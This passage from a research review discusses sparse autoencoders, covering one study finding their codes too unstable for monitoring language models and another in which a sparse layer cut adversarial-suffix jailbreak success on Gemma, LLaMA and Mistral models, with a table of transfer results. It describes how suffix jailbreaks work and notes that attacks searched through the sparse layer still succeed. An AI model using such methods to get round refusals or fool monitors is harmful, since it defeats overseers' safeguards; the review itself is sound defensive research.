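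The selection of text pairs also suggests that the codes are far from random. Li and colleagues required the two texts in a pair to have an initial overlap ratio below 0.30, and relaxed the limit to 0.35 for the smallest model. Their main autoencoder has about 131,000 units. If 100 were active in each code, two random codes would have an average overlap ratio below 0.001. Some of the extra overlap may come from the experiment's design, because every text ended with the same short question about its topic.

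This study shows that a small, deliberate change to the input can rearrange a learned sparse code, which the accuracy tests could not show. Li and colleagues did not test whether a readout would then give a wrong label. They conclude that the codes may be unsuitable for monitoring language models unless someone finds a way to make them more stable.

### A sparse layer that made jailbreaks harder

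Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, obtained a result more favourable to sparsity. They studied jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to produce harmful output it would normally refuse. At one layer of each model, they replaced the activations with a pretrained sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, without retraining the models or blocking the gradients.

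Researchers tested six open models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families with two published attacks that add a string of text to a harmful request. The median success rate of one attack fell from 55.0 to 19.05 per cent when the models included a sparse layer. The rate for the other attack, which does not use gradients, fell from 19.35 to 9.7 per cent.

The strength of this evidence depends on how the attacks were made, and the paper is inconsistent about that. The main text describes attacks optimised against the model being tested, but the caption to the plot describes the same results as a transfer test, using attacks made for the original model. Attacks optimised against the tested model would be a much harder test of the sparse layer.

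Saiyed and colleagues also varied the number of active units in an autoencoder of about 16,000 units attached to Gemma-2 9B. These were transfer tests, and each figure is based on about 218 requests.

| Average number of active units | Share active | Success of attacks made without the sparse layer, tried with it | Success of attacks made with the sparse layer, tried without it |
|---|---|---|---|
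| 11 | 0.07% | 0.9% | 26.0% |
| 36 | 0.2% | 3.2% | 18.1% |
| 68 | 0.4% | 14.4% | 28.8% |
| 138 | 0.8% | 15.6% | 35.8% |
| 310 | 1.9% | 21.2% | 43.8% |

Attacks made for the original model worked less well as the code became sparser. The distance between codes cannot explain this trend, because it shrinks as codes become sparser. Random codes with 310 active units are about 152 swaps from a tie, while those with 11 are about six.

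A simpler explanation is that a code with 11 active units gives a cruder reconstruction. An attack string tuned to the original activations may then fail because the later layers receive different ones. A crude reconstruction could also make the model worse at tasks generally, including harmful ones. Saiyed and colleagues did find a trade-off between robustness and normal performance, which depended on the layer where they inserted the autoencoder.

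The last column shows that an attacker can still find attacks that work by searching through the sparse layer. Attacks made with that layer in place worked on the original model in 18 to 44 per cent of cases.

Saiyed and colleagues suggest that the sparse layer changes the landscape in which an attack searches for a successful string. Like the rationale for the top-k defence, this explanation concerns how hard errors are to find, not how many exist. The new defence leaves the gradients available, so it won't necessarily fail for the same reason. But these experiments used existing attacks with fixed search limits, and top-k networks had also looked robust against such attacks before someone designed one for them.

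Saiyed and colleagues measured how similar two texts' codes were by dividing the number of active units they shared by the number active in either. But a jailbreak's success rate does not measure how many units had to change. To test Hawkins's explanation, an experiment would have to record both how many active units an attack replaced and whether that same attack changed the answer.
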